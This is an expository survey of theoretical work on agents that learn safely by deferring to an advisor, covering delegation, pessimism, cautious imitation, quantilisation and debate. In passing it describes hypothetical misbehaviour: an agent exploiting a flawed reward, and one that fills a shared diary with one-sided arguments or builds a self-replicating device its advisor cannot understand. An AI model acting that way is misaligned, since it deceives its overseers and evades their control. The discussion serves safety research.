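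Kosoy calls optimality relative to the advisor's beliefs "arguably the best we can expect". Prior knowledge limits what anyone can guarantee, as the two-button machine showed, but Kosoy argues that a designer can reasonably expect an agent to do as well as the designer's own knowledge allows. An advisor who accepted the theorem's assumptions would have no reason to expect any other agent to do substantially better over a long horizon.

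This standard is too low if somebody else knows more than the advisor. An agent that relies only on the advisor may take b even when the advisor's colleague knows that b is a trap. The corollary also does not cover biases outside the advisor's beliefs. The advisor that keeps postponing the upgrade may understand the machine perfectly, but it does not act on what it knows.

The 2019 paper has no equivalent of the corollary. Kosoy has suggested judging the advisor's actions by its beliefs in that paper's setting too, but this would require environments whose state is partly hidden, and the paper's proof covers only fully visible ones. The 2017 corollary also requires the stronger kind of advisor, whose most likely action must in this case be optimal by its own beliefs.

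The agent can also lead a well-informed advisor into situations the advisor does not understand. One reader asked Kosoy what would happen if the agent was carrying out a plan to build a nuclear reactor and the advisor did not know how reactors work. Kosoy proposed that the advisor keep a diary of its reasoning, which would count as part of the environment. The advisor would not build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of how it works, so the agent would have to write one before going ahead. Kosoy offered this as an idea that still needed formal analysis.

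## Aiming to match the advisor instead of surpassing it

A habitual or biased advisor may never show the agent the best action, and then no algorithm can reliably find it. Some researchers therefore set the agent an easier goal by dropping the support condition and measuring regret relative to the advisor's own policy. By this standard, an agent that pauses the machine forever has no regret if its advisor does the same.

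The goal is still demanding. An agent could match the advisor exactly by delegating in every round, so it must also delegate less and less often and avoid traps as it takes over.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with one set of beliefs about how the world works and another about how the advisor chooses actions. Each can cover any countable set of possibilities that includes the truth, such as everything a computer program could simulate. The advisor may be random, lazy or wrong. The agent's models of the world can depend on the whole history, so no situation has to recur.

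The designer sets a pessimism level between 0 and 1. In each round, the agent does the following.

1. It ranks the world-models by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones, stopping when their combined probability exceeds the pessimism level.
2. It finds the policy that does best in the worst of these models. The value of that policy in that model is the pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world-model and one advisor model at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates what that advisor would earn in that world.
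4. It delegates if the result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise, it follows the policy from step 2.

In the earlier example, a earns 0.6 per round, and one of b and c earns 1 while the other is a trap. If the agent considers the two worlds equally likely and its pessimism level is 0.95, it keeps both worlds. Each of b and c is a trap in one of these worlds, so the agent plans to take a, and the pessimistic value is 0.6. If the agent knows that the advisor always takes a, the calculation in step 3 also gives 0.6, so the agent never delegates and earns the same as the advisor.

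Now suppose b is the good action and the advisor takes it 5% of the time. If the agent knows these probabilities, it expects the advisor to earn 0.62 per round in the world where b is good. With a margin drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, it delegates about one round in 200. The advisor takes b in one delegation out of 20, so the agent first sees b after about 4,000 rounds. It observes that b earns 1, rules out the other world, and takes b from then on.

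Kosoy's agent would have trusted b as soon as the advisor chose it, because each of its hypotheses links the advisor's behaviour to the state of the world. Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps its beliefs about the advisor separate from its beliefs about the world, so it learns about b only from what happens after the advisor chooses it. This slows the agent's learning but protects it from an advisor that trusts a harmful action.

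In the earlier ruin example, action b earns more than action a but carries a 1% risk of ruin per use. Suppose a pessimistic agent initially thinks b is equally likely to be harmless or to carry this risk. At a pessimism level of 0.95, it plans for the risk, and so takes action a whenever it acts by itself, until the advisor has used b about 293 times without ruin.

### What the pessimistic agent achieves

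Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy is at least as high as that of the advisor's policy in the limit, and the probability of delegating goes to zero. The proof assumes that the rewards the agent receives stay above some positive number, so the zero-value rule in step 4 cannot apply forever. Neither result bounds how long this takes.

They also give an example in which the agent does better than its advisor. The advisor tosses a fair coin in each round. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2, so the advisor's value is 3/4. If the agent simply alternated between the two, its value from any round with tails would be

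1/2 + γ / (2(1 + γ))

which is below 3/4 for every γ below 1. Since the agent's value must at least approach 3/4, its long-run share of heads has to be above one half, whatever its pessimism level. The theorem does not show that the agent settles on heads. This advisor meets the support condition for every ε below 1/2, so Kosoy's result would give the stronger guarantee that regret relative to the optimal policy vanishes as the horizon grows.

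### Events that have never happened before

The main safety result concerns unprecedented events. Let E be any event that a program can recognise from the history within a certain time limit. The agent's set of world-models includes one that matches the true world until E happens and predicts zero reward forever after. Before E happens, no evidence can distinguish this zero-reward model from the truth, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. If the pessimism level is high enough, the agent keeps the zero-reward model, and any plan that would immediately cause E has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent does something else or delegates.

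The probability that the agent ever causes E before the advisor does is at most

(1 − pessimism level) / (initial probability of the gloomy model)

If the gloomy model starts with a probability of one in a million, the pessimism level must be at least 0.99999999 to keep this risk below 1%. The designer does not have to describe E or even think of it.

This result covers the trap that the advisor enters once in a billion rounds, which Kosoy's theorem excludes by assumption. A sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to enter the trap before the advisor does. However, the advisor might still enter it during a delegation, and this result does not rule out the agent repeating something the advisor has already done.

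The theorem also applies to good events. If nobody has ever upgraded the machine, a very pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to do so. It may need to see the advisor upgrade once, which an advisor with no support for upgrading will never do. Dropping the support condition therefore extends the guarantee to more advisors, but it does not give the agent a safe way to discover actions that they all avoid.

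### A simpler version with a rate

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, achieve a similar effect by changing the rewards the agent considers possible. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes it could also receive a large negative reward, −L. Once it is used to high rewards, it expects that trying anything new could gain it little and might lose it a lot. It hands control to an advisor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. To explore, it also hands over control at random, with probability t^(−1/3) in round t, for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) rounds at a time.

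This agent can have several advisors and learns to do at least about as well as the best of them. The number of rounds in which it falls short by more than a fixed amount grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + x) for any positive x, where T is the total number of rounds. Learning to match the best advisor can still take a long time. At γ = 0.99, exploration alone takes up about 70% of rounds around the millionth round, 26% around the billionth and 4% around the trillionth.

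For the agent never to cause E before an advisor does, L must double with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises E. The agent considers every computable world, so no computer can run it exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen also acknowledge that the agent cannot distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may be unable to achieve something that none of its advisors could.

### Advice that carries over to similar states

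Plaut and colleagues assume that advice for one state is nearly as good in similar states, instead of using world-models. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers only the probability of catastrophe. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) shows that an agent that avoids catastrophe in this sense also earns nearly as much as its advisor. The version published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, has a new algorithm and different bounds.

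The advisor is deterministic and may be suboptimal. States are points in an n-dimensional space, and there can be infinitely many of them. Let π(s) be the advisor's action in state s, and let P(s, a) be the probabilities of the possible next states after action a. The main assumption is that, for any two states s and s′,

difference between P(s, π(s)) and P(s, π(s′)) ≤ λ × distance between s and s′

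The difference is the largest change in the probability of any set of next states, and λ is a constant the agent does not need to know. If λ is 2 and the states are 0.01 apart, following the advice for the neighbouring state raises the probability of a crash in the next round by at most 0.02.

The agent also has a list of policies the advisor might be following, each with a weight. The published algorithm for two actions works as follows.

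1. The agent draws a proposed action according to the weights.
2. It searches its records for a nearby state in which the advisor took that action.
3. If there is no such state, it asks the advisor, takes the advisor's action, and records the state and the action.
4. If there is one, it takes the proposed action.
5. In a randomly chosen share of rounds, it asks the advisor in any case and reduces the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.

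Suppose the state is the distance to an obstacle, and the advisor brakes at anything under 30 metres. If the agent has seen the advisor accelerate at 50 metres and the search radius is 3 metres, it may accelerate at 52 metres without asking. The first time it considers accelerating at 20 metres, it finds no nearby record of the advisor doing so and asks. At 29 metres it might wrongly accelerate because the advisor did so at 31 metres, but the assumption limits the harm this can do.

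### How often this agent asks

Over T rounds, both the number of questions and the total regret relative to the advisor grow at most roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The regret bound has an extra logarithmic factor. The 2025 version had an exponent of (4n+1)/(4n+2) for questions and 2n/(2n+1) for regret, so the new algorithm has a better bound on questions and a slightly worse one on regret. As T grows, both totals shrink toward zero as a share of T, but slowly when the state has many dimensions. The table shows the share of rounds spent asking, assuming all the constants are 1.

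| Dimensions n | Exponent | Share of 1 million rounds | Share of 1 billion rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 10% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.92 | 32% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 53% | 39% |

The agent needs precedents throughout the space, and halving the search radius in ten dimensions multiplies the number of neighbourhoods to cover by about 1,000. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest starting the agent with a set of recorded advice. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, because it has to measure the similarity of states perfectly and preparing the list of candidate policies takes a lot of computation.

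The advisor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. "Brake below some distance" qualifies if the distribution of the next state is always spread out enough that an adversary could not place the state exactly at the cutoff. The 2024 paper shows that without some such restriction, any agent that asks for advice in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its advisor would certainly avoid it.

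### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

To extend their result from safety to reward, Plaut and colleagues split the regret into two parts. The first compares the agent's actions with what the advisor would do in the same states. The second arises because the agent may end up in worse states than the advisor would have reached alone. An agent that enters a trap and then behaves exactly as the advisor would there incurs no further regret of the first kind, but a great deal of the second.

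In the catastrophe problem, each action has a score between 0 and 1, originally the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. Suppose the agent's total score falls short of the advisor's by at most R for every assignment of scores that lets advice carry over to similar states. The scores can then measure the probability of moving to any chosen set of states, so the agent's chance of being in that set differs from the advisor's by at most R in every round. Over T rounds, the regret from states is therefore at most TR and the regret from actions at most R, for a total of at most (T + 1)R. If R is 0.001, the agent loses at most about one unit of reward per thousand rounds.

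The agent never uses the rewards it receives, so the guarantee holds for every reward function that meets the assumptions, but the agent cannot learn that one action earns more than another. Plaut and colleagues allow for suboptimal advisors, and describe their definition of regret as more general because an optimal advisor is a special case. They do not discuss advisors that act at random. Kosoy's agent would use the variety in such an advisor's actions to find better ones.

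In comparing their work with Kosoy's, they emphasise that Kosoy's bound describes how regret depends on the discount factor and does not show that average regret per round shrinks over time. They also object that Kosoy's method requires finitely many states and hypotheses, whereas theirs requires only finitely many actions. The first difference matters less in practice than it might seem, because their algorithm also needs to know the number of rounds in advance. The second is an advantage for a robot that never sees exactly the same scene twice.

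### Copying a random advisor

The imitator designed by Cohen and colleagues also ignores rewards, but it can copy an advisor that acts at random. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible advisor model gives it, and asks the advisor with the remaining probability. A model is plausible if its current probability is at least α times the combined probability of all the models ranked at or above it. If the true model starts with probability w, it remains plausible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.

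As long as the true model is plausible, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action on its own than the advisor is. It may also ask the advisor, who may then take that action. In any round, the total probability of the action is therefore at most (1 + the probability of asking) times the advisor's probability, and so at most twice the advisor's. If the advisor's chance of stepping into a trap is never more than one in a billion, the imitator's is never more than two in a billion. In the ruin example, an imitator that had learned to take b as rarely as the advisor does would run about the same risk of ruin.

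Some disasters build up over many rounds, so small increases in probability can compound. Cohen and colleagues prove that an event's probability under the imitator goes to zero as its probability under the advisor does. But the bound is very weak. With two actions, w = 0.5, α = 0.1 and 100 rounds, it is uninformative unless the event's probability under the advisor is below about 10^(−460). The bound also applies only while the true model remains plausible, and only if the environment responds to an action the same way whoever chose it.

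The imitator did much better in a simulation. The advisor recommended restaurants to three demanding clients, using four yes-or-no features that it chose at random with fixed probabilities for each client. A client would quit if the recommendations seemed to follow the wrong probabilities. The imitator started with about half a million possible advisor models. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 rounds, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation. The imitator asked the advisor about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. The general theorem limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about 10^50 in this case, which is too large to indicate how many questions to expect.

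*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) suggests restraining a reward-seeking agent by penalising it for departing from this cautious imitator's behaviour. Suppose one advisor model has probability 0.99 and never takes b, while another has probability 0.01 and takes b half the time. An ordinary weighted average gives b a probability of 0.005, so the penalty for always taking b is ln 200, or about 5.3, which a large enough reward could outweigh. The cautious imitator gives b a probability of zero, which makes the penalty infinite. The paper sums up this rule as "Don't do anything I might never do". The agent could still favour the better of the actions that every plausible model allows.

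### The approaches compared

| Work | Assumption about the advisor | Standard | Number of states | Can a computer run it? | Can the agent exceed the advisor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy (2019) | Takes only safe actions, and some best action with probability above ε in every state | Optimal policy | Finite | Yes, with a manageable list of hypotheses | Yes, Kosoy proves it |
| Cohen and Hutter | Follows a policy from a countable set | Advisor's value in the long run | Unlimited | Only with very simple world-models | Yes in one proved example, but with no general guarantee |
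| Ebtekar and Cohen | At least one available; must be safe for the agent to be safe | Best advisor's value | Unlimited | No | Sometimes, but not through simple unprecedented events |
| Plaut and colleagues | Deterministic, learnable, and gives advice that carries over to similar states | Advisor's total reward | Infinite, in n dimensions | Yes, but at a high cost | Not by design, because it ignores rewards |
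| Cohen and colleagues | Follows a policy from a countable set, possibly at random | Similarity to the advisor's behaviour | Unlimited | In principle, with time-limited advisor models | Not by design, because it ignores rewards |

### The case for each target

The strongest practical argument for matching the advisor is that the designer does not have to know ε. Estimating ε requires independent knowledge of the best action in every state, and if the designer had that, the agent might not need an advisor. It is much easier to judge whether an advisor's overall performance is acceptable. Plaut and colleagues have in mind settings like surgery and driving, where a qualified person is already present and automation would mainly save that person's time.

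Ebtekar and Cohen add that the optimal policy may be the wrong target. A designer can rarely express everything that matters in a reward function, and an agent that maximises a flawed one may do so in a harmful way. An agent that does only what its advisors would do cannot exploit such a flaw in situations they would never enter. Kosoy's regret bound assumes the rewards are correct, so it gives no protection if they are wrong.

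However, an agent that only matches its advisor may miss most of the attainable value. Cohen and Hutter say their proposal's value depends on the agent significantly outperforming some advisors. They argue that people often overlook patterns that are 99% likely to be real given what they have seen, and that a 99% pessimistic agent could use these patterns. This is plausible, but their general theorem guarantees only advisor-level performance.

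Whether matching the advisor is good enough therefore depends largely on how close the advisor comes to the highest possible reward. If the advisor earns 98% of it, a designer who aims only to match the advisor gives up little reward and avoids an assumption that is hard to check. But an agent that perfectly matched the advisor in the earlier example, which never clears a jam, would end up earning nothing.

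## Widening the range of what the advisor might do

A designer who wants the agent to do better than the advisor can try to change what the advisor does. In Kosoy's theorem, the advisor is whatever policy chooses an action when the agent asks. It could be a committee, a person who rolls a die to choose, or a person who reads a written argument before acting. Any of these can create some chance that the advisor takes a best action it would otherwise never take, but can also create some chance that it takes an unsafe one.

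### Mixing several advisors

Suppose that in some state one of ten advisors takes the best action 30% of the time and the other nine never do. If the designer picks one of the ten at random for every delegation, the mixture takes the best action with probability 0.03. The agent then needs 33 delegations on average to see it, compared with three or four if it could always ask the right advisor. The designer has to draw again for each delegation, because drawing one advisor at the start and keeping it gives a 90% chance of choosing one that never takes the best action in that state.

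Mixing helps most when the advisors have different gaps. Suppose there are ten states and ten advisors, and each advisor always takes the best action in a different state but has a safe, inferior habit in the other nine. No single advisor satisfies the support condition, but the mixture satisfies it for every ε below 0.1. The agent can therefore learn the best action in all ten states, while an agent that only matched the best single advisor would take the best action in one. Mixing doesn't help in a state where all the advisors share an inferior habit, as professional Go players apparently did.

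The mixture is safe only if all ten advisors are. If the designer is 95% sure that each one is safe, and their faults are independent, the designer can be only 60% sure that all ten are. One careless advisor that takes an unsafe action 1% of the time gives the mixture a δ of 0.001. Even then, the agent may conclude that the action is safe and take it in every round, as in the ruin example.

A veto reduces this danger. One advisor proposes an action, and the group carries it out only if the other nine consider it safe. Otherwise they fall back on something everyone accepts. An unsafe proposal is carried out only if none of the others recognises it as unsafe, but fearful advisors have more influence. If each of the nine independently approves the best action with probability 0.9, the overall probability of taking it falls from 0.03 to 0.012, and it falls to zero if even one member always objects.

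### Deliberate variation

An advisor may know that several actions are safe and still always choose the same one. The designer can ask it to vary. If the advisor considers m actions safe, a best action is among them, and the advisor picks from them at random in a share v of its delegations, then

probability of the best action ≥ v/m

With five safe actions, the advisor's chance of randomly picking the best one at each step is 0.02 if it varies its choice a tenth of the time and 0.2 if it always does. In both cases it makes about four other random picks before it picks the best action, so varying every time takes no more random picks and finds the best action ten times sooner.

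This remedy suits the advisors that never upgraded their machine, whether from short-sightedness or procrastination. If they agree that upgrading is harmless, they can toss a coin to choose between upgrading and waiting, and the agent will see an upgrade after two delegations on average.

Widening the range adds danger because the advisor has less experience of the actions it now tries. Someone who has used one route 500 times without an accident has good evidence that it is safe, but no such evidence about the alternatives. Suppose the advisor wrongly classes an action as safe 1% of the time, independently for each action. A list of five actions then has about a 5% chance of containing at least one mistake, and a list of 50 has about a 40% chance. The longer list is more likely to include the best action, but it also divides v/m by ten.

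If the best action is not on the list, its probability is zero whatever v is. The advisor could instead choose among all possible actions, but those include the traps. Randomness gives the advisor no information about actions it has never considered.

Variation is also awkward when there is no list of options to choose from at random. In an online discussion, one researcher observed that people often fail to follow a plan because they didn't think of it, not because they rejected it. The researcher suggested changing incidental circumstances, such as the order in which options appear or a random word the person reads beforehand, but accepted that this could sometimes spoil the decision. For example, making the room slightly warmer is a bad way to vary someone's choice about wearing a jacket. At best, this method leads to plans the person could have thought of on another day.

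### Plans that come with an explanation

Varying the circumstances does not help an advisor that doesn't know the reasoning behind a plan. A reader asked Kosoy why anyone should assume an advisor that avoids catastrophes and sometimes takes an optimal action. Kosoy replied that the assumption may be reasonable for an advisor working alone but not for one working with an agent, because an advisor's choices depend on what it has in mind as well as on what it sees. If the agent carries out half of a plan and then delegates, the advisor sees the half-finished work but not the reasoning behind it, so it cannot continue as it would have if it had done the first half itself. Kosoy therefore proposed a diary, a written record of the reasoning that both can read, and suggested that the agent's hypotheses could include the assumption that writing in it has no side effects.

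The state then includes the diary's contents. An advisor that does not understand nuclear reactors has zero probability of starting to build one when the diary is empty, but the probability might be 0.2 when the diary contains a convincing explanation. The support condition must now also hold for the writing, because the explanation must be one the advisor could have produced.

The condition is easier to satisfy than it sounds because it applies to one action at a time. Suppose an explanation has 20 steps, and at each point the advisor has a 50% chance of writing the right next step. The advisor would write the whole explanation correctly only about once in a million attempts, but the condition still holds for any ε below 0.5. An agent that already knows the advisor's habits and the right steps can write all 20 itself, since the advisor might write each of them.

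The reader responded to the diary proposal with the nuclear reactor problem, and added that having the agent write down its plan first would amount to making the agent transparent. Kosoy agreed, but pointed out that the designer would not need a separate technique for transparency, because it would follow from the advisor's refusal to act without an explanation.

Another critic imagined an agent rewarded for the number of paperclips it makes. The agent builds a complicated gadget, and the advisor does not realise that the gadget is a self-replicating robot that will turn everything into paperclips. Kosoy answered that an advisor does not build complicated things it does not understand, so the agent could not build this one until the diary contained an explanation of it. This answer depends on the assumption about the advisor, because an advisor that sometimes assembles unfamiliar devices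 from plausible instructions would allow the agent to do the same.

The critic also asked whether the method is any safer than having a person review every action. Kosoy replied that the current version is more or less that kind of review, done with fewer resources and a very conservative reviewer.

Kosoy also noted that the agent could fill the diary with every argument the advisor might have thought of in favor of a plan, and leave out every argument against it. Each entry would pass the check, but the selection would be misleading. Kosoy therefore thinks the diary is not enough protection, and hopes to strengthen it with debate, in which an opponent argues the other side.

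Experiments with language models and image classifiers partly support debate. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with one-sided advice on problems in code, logic and mathematics. Debate helped only when the model judging the arguments was above a certain level of capability.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a simpler test. Stronger agents selected four of an image's 36 cells, and a weak classifier had to identify the image from those four. In the one-sided version, a single agent chose all four cells to support its answer, while in the debates an opponent chose half of them. If the classifier had learned only from randomly chosen cells, the one-sided agent's answers became less accurate the harder it searched for persuasive evidence. The decline ranged from 3.1% to 22.8% across six sets of images, while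 accuracy under debate stayed about level.

Debate's advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the classifier on evidence that the agents had selected. On handwritten digits, the classifier reached 95.8% accuracy with one-sided evidence and at most 92.3% with debate. An advisor that allows for an author's selective use of evidence may therefore not need an opponent to challenge that author. But the classifier learned to allow for selection from thousands of images with known answers, and nobody can train an advisor that way on its first reactor.

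Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* raises the concern that models will become convincing faster than they become accurate on questions that are hard to check. A convincing but wrong explanation would be worse for Kosoy's agent than no explanation, because the advisor might act on it and the agent would then treat an unsafe action as safe.

### Tolerating some losses while danger lasts

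None of these remedies helps an advisor that faces a danger it cannot remove in time. Kosoy's 2017 essay on catastrophe mitigation handles this case by relaxing the safety requirement while keeping the support condition.

In a dangerous state, the advisor may act arbitrarily with probability δ in each round, and the environment may cause a disaster with the same probability. The essay also includes corrupt states, in which the rewards or the advisor may be unreliable, so the agent must avoid them.

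Let τ be the average number of rounds the optimal way out of danger takes. Kosoy's bound applies when τ is much shorter than the planning horizon and a disaster would be likely within the horizon if the danger persisted. The agent's regret relative to the optimal policy is then at most

constant × (δ / (1 − γ)) × (τ(1 − γ))^(1/4)

The constant depends on ε and the number of hypotheses. The proof starts with an imaginary world in which the disasters of probability δ never happen. There the advisor meets the ordinary requirements relative to the way out, so an analysis like the one for Kosoy's main theorem limits the agent's regret to the order of (τ(1 − γ))^(1/4). Kosoy sets the rewards in this world so that every round in danger reduces the reward by at least half a unit. The number of extra rounds in danger is therefore at most about the regret divided by 1 − γ. Putting the disasters back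 adds a risk of δ for each of those rounds, and multiplying δ by the limit on their number gives the bound.

In the earlier example of the bomb with an n-digit code, δ is about 1/n⁵, the horizon is about n⁶ rounds, and τ is about n. The bound is then a constant times n^(−1/4), so the agent's probability of failure shrinks at least that fast as n grows, while the probability that the advisor fails when acting alone goes to one.

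With a 30-digit code, the bomb would go off after about 24 million rounds on average, and the advisor would need more than a billion rounds to find the code by typing at random. Suppose the agent has ten candidate codes, and the advisor confirms the right one with probability 0.05 whenever it sees it. The agent could enter each candidate in turn and give the advisor 90 chances to confirm it, re-entering the last digit whenever the advisor deletes it. This takes at most about 2,400 rounds, and the bomb has about a 0.01% chance of going off in that time. The agent has a 1% chance of passing over the right code, in which case it can go through the list again.

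The general bound is far weaker than this. If the constant is 1, it allows a failure probability of up to 43% at 30 digits and falls to 1% only at 100 million digits.

Kosoy notes that one can read a partly entered code as a plan that the advisor may or may not approve, so the example is also a small formal model of an explained plan. The advisor types any given digit with probability 1/3, so it might take any single step of the plan, even though it would almost never complete the whole plan.

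The main danger comes after the bomb is disarmed, when the advisor must again never take an unsafe action. Kosoy considers this requirement reasonably realistic because the agent only needs to be able to bring about some arrangement of the world that the advisor would endorse and in which the advisor could handle any remaining danger.

### Limiting how far the agent departs from the advisor

A designer who cannot make δ zero can limit how much the agent multiplies it. Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed, does this. A quantiliser starts from a base policy, such as the advisor's, and ranks the actions by their estimated reward. It keeps actions from the top of the ranking until their combined probability under the base policy reaches a chosen fraction q, then picks among them in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 0.1, it chooses at random from the top tenth of what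 the base policy would do.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Multiplying each action's probability by its cost and adding up therefore gives, for any cost that is never negative,

average cost under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × average cost under the base policy

The designer does not need to know the costs. If a rule made some action more than 1/q times as likely as before, the guarantee would fail whenever that action was the only costly one. A quantiliser gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as this limit allows, so no other rule with the same guarantee earns a higher estimated reward.

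Suppose the base policy takes the best action 1% of the time and enters a trap once in a million decisions. For the table, also suppose that the estimates wrongly rank the trap first and the best action second.

| q | Best action | Trap, per decision | Trap within 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
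| 0.001 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |

Reducing q from 1 to 0.01 makes the agent about 100 times as likely to take the best action. Reducing it further only adds risk, but a designer who relies on the estimates will think that performance is still improving, because the estimates rank the trap as the best action. *Embedded Agency* (2019) criticises quantilisation for this reason, since lowering q seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. It also raises the questions of where a trustworthy base policy would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected error. An advisor is one possible source of the policy, but estimating its expected error is the same problem as measuring δ.

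Quantilisation makes better use of an advisor's rare good choices, but it cannot introduce actions the advisor never takes, because multiplying a probability of zero by 1/q still gives zero. A quantiliser based on a deterministic advisor therefore always takes the same action as the advisor. Quantilisation also does not correct an advisor's bias. In the ruin example, the advisor takes the harmful action b 5% of the time because b earns more than a. A quantiliser with q = 0.05 takes b every time, which is 20 times as often and the most the bound allows.

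### From single decisions to long tasks

The limit of 1/q applies to one decision, and over many decisions the factors can multiply. For example, a trading program might buy or sell one share every minute, with a base policy that tosses a coin. Another computer records the trades as zeros and ones and, after a million of them, runs the file as a program. If the trading program chose its trades so that the file contained harmful software, each trade would be only twice as likely as under the base policy, but the whole sequence would be 2^1,000,000 times as likely.

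Quantilising whole policies instead of single decisions avoids this, but a designer can rarely list and rank all possible policies. Kosoy's version for Markov decision processes, the finite environments used throughout the theory, assumes that the unknown cost is a penalty attached to states. Let Z(s) be the discounted share of time the agent's policy spends in state s, and let B(s) be the same share for the base policy. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

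average reward − k × the largest value of Z(s)/B(s) over all states

The largest ratio plays the same role as 1/q. If we know only that the penalty averages at most 1 under the base policy, then in the worst case it falls entirely on the state where the ratio is largest. The designer sets k according to how serious the hidden penalties might be.

Suppose the base policy spends 5% of its time in a state that earns 1 per round and the rest in a state that earns 0.6, and the agent can choose between them freely. Staying in the better state raises the average reward from 0.62 to 1 and the largest ratio from 1 to 20. The agent will stay there if k is below 0.02 and will otherwise behave like the base policy. It never enters a state that the base policy never visits, because the ratio would be infinite.

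Kosoy proved that the best such policy needs no memory of earlier states, though it may have to randomise, and that a computer can find it in polynomial time. But the agent must already know how the environment works. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an earlier quantilising agent that does not need this knowledge. It wanders at random until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with high observed rewards, and stays there. Its regret is close to zero when few states give false rewards, but in an environment with traps, it would fall into one while wandering.

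Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the original idea on three simulated tasks whose stated rewards differed from what the designer wanted. In one, the program had to make a one-legged robot hop, but the stated reward was for leaning forward. Quantilisers did better on all three tasks than programs that maximised the stated reward. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 also did much better at hopping than plain imitation of the human demonstrations, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks.

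One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where quantilisation had a theoretical guarantee. The guarantee requires that the stated reward never underestimate the true one by more than a fixed amount, though it may overestimate it. It also assumes that the agent knows the base policy exactly, whereas Carey's programs learned from recorded games. Pinball had 380 recordings, so the top 1% was about four games. An agent that used quantilisation on its advisor's rarest good choices would face the same shortage of examples.

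Kosoy planned to combine quantilisation with delegation, so that the agent would learn the base policy by watching its advisor. The advisor would no longer have to be ε-sane, but the regret bound would be weaker. It would compare the agent with the best quantilised policy instead of the optimal one, and would include an extra term proportional to the rate at which the advisor itself falls into traps. The agent might still be unable to take actions that the advisor never takes.
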